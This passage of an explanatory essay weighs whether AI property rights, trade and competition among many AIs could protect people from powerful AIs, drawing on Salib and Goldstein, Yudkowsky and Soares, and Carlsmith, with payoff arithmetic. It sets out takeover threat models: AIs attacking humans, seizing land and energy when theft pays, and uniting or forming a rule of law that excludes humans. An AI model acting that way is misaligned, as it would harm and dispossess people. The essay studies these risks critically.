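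A treaty would not solve this, because nobody would be left to sue if one side destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein also reject giving AIs only a right not to be shut down. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs grew stronger, and the right would help an AI roughly as much as it hurt the AI's owner. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. An AI could then sell a cancer treatment for computing time, and a court could enforce the sale. Billions of small trades like this would make peace more valuable than victory. AIs would also have property to lose, so fines could deter them.

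Say trade adds 40 to each side's score when both keep the peace, so that the top left cell becomes 90, 90. Attacking a peaceful partner now brings in less than trading with it. But if one side expects an attack, it should still attack. When $p$ is the probability that the other side will be peaceful, peace is the better choice if

$$90p \geq 80p + 20(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p \geq \tfrac{2}{3}$$

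If trade added 300 instead of 40, a probability of about 7% would be enough. Very large gains from trade can therefore support peace between parties that hardly trust each other. But if the AI became so strong that attacking a peaceful humanity was worth 95 to it, a peace worth 90 would no longer restrain it.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an online essay favourable to the proposal, says that a model with two unified players and two choices each is too simple. Several AIs might compete for human customers, which could get people better terms, or they might unite against humans.

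Some advocates of voluntary cooperation see civilisation as a network in which people and institutions with very different goals make requests of one another. They hope to bring AIs into this network instead of trying to give one supreme AI perfect values. The American constitution sets institutions against each other so that none needs to be trustworthy on its own. AIs could restrain one another in a similar way, and each would have reason to defend a system that let it use the others' skills. Trying to build a single ruling AI might also be dangerous before it succeeded, because a nuclear power that expected a rival to take over the world could attack first.

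Consent is poor protection for people who can't judge what they are agreeing to. A much cleverer trader could offer them deals that they would accept and later regret. Voluntary exchange among humans has done very little for orangutans, even though orangutans can do things that people can't.

### When the land is worth more than the work

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could have something to sell even if AIs became better than them at every job. Suppose an AI can spend an hour cleaning a furnace or making 1,000 paperclips, and a person needs ten hours to clean the furnace. The AI should hire the person to clean it for anything less than 1,000 paperclips' worth of goods. This is comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a job, not on who does it faster.

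But the person also uses land and energy. Suppose the AI could make 500 paperclips from what the person uses in those ten hours. It still gains by keeping the person, whose work saves it 1,000. Now suppose it invents a robot that cleans the furnace for 100 paperclips' worth of metal and power. The person's work is then worth no more than 100 paperclips to the AI, which could make 500 by taking the land and energy. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than theft.

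Let $w$ be the value of a person's work to the AI, $r$ the value of the land and energy that the person uses, and $k$ the cost of taking them. Even if the work were free, a paperclip maximiser would gain by taking them when

$$r - k > w$$

With the cleaning robot, theft pays if it costs less than 400 paperclips.

The land could be valuable. If one person's food takes 2,000 square metres of farmland, and each square metre receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, the land receives about $2 \times 10^{10}$ joules a day. A human body uses about $10^7$ joules a day. Solar panels that captured a fifth of the sunlight would supply 400 times as much energy as the person uses. To be worth more than the land, the person would have to do more useful work than machines running on all that energy.

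Abundant energy in space might postpone the danger, because an AI could at first grow faster there than by fighting people for farmland. A linear maximiser would still want the farmland later. Salib and Goldstein design their proposed rights for AIs that are only moderately powerful. They expect useful trade to last longer than many people think, but they don't claim that their proposal would work forever.

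### A rule of law that leaves people out

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book, that a society of AIs would need property rights among its members but could leave humans out. People don't conclude that a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from his own hens, and an AI that took land from people might likewise not worry its AI partners.

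Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to build trust by inspecting each other's minds or designing a joint successor. People couldn't safely take part, because they probably couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. A law that gave people most of the Earth would then be like a city charter that made mice the owners and required the human residents to obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how the humans would take over the city, but they expect the mice to end up with little or no power.

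A weak AI might have a selfish reason to want a rule that protects everyone, including humans. If the strong may rob anyone who can't fight back, the weak AI could be next. But the AIs could also agree to protect every AI and no humans, as long as they could tell the two apart.

When human work is worth less than human land, then, contracts among people and AIs and laws among AIs are not enough on their own to protect people. People might still keep some of what they have if AIs would lose too much by taking it. Like blue facing a stronger red, they could hope to keep about as much as the AIs would lose in taking it, though that amount would shrink as the AIs grew stronger. To keep more, people would depend on AIs that cared about them or about keeping their word.

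### Many slightly wrong goals

Suppose the AIs do care about people, but have slightly wrong values. Many writers on AI risk fear that a future designed very thoroughly for one set of values would be almost worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. Carlsmith calls this value fragility and asks whether having many such AIs would reduce the problem.

He sees the appeal of the idea but hasn't found a convincing reason for it. If the AIs divide the universe, people might get paperclips in one part, staples in another and thumbtacks in a third, which is no better for them than paperclips everywhere. Rivals might stop any one AI from pushing its values to extremes, or their constant contact might produce a healthier culture, but he finds it hard to say how either would lead to what people want. Having many AIs may help with a different problem, because an AI that must share the spoils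 of a takeover with many others has less to gain by joining one.

Another hope is that at least one of the AIs will have exactly the right values. Say each has an independent chance of one in a thousand, and 1,000 AIs share the universe equally. The chance that at least one gets it right is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

instead of 0.1% with a single AI. But that one AI would have only a thousandth of the matter. The expected share in the right hands is 0.1% either way. Someone who mainly wants a safe home for humanity should much prefer the thousand AIs, while someone who values every galaxy equally should be indifferent.

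Bargaining might do better than luck. Suppose a good world needs ten ingredients, such as love, variety and freedom, and is nearly worthless without any one of them. Ten AIs each want all but one of the ingredients, and each is indifferent to a different one. If a single AI takes everything, or if they divide the territory, every world lacks something essential. But dividing the territory would also leave each AI with full value only from its own tenth of the universe, because the other nine regions would each lack something it wants and so be nearly worthless to it. If they all built worlds with all ten ingredients, and each ingredient used a tenth of the matter, each AI would get 90% of what it could have had alone. People would then get good worlds even though no single AI wanted all ten ingredients.

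A deal among the AIs works only if they make different mistakes and can enforce it. AIs trained in similar ways on similar data might all be missing the same ingredient, and then none of them would ask for it.
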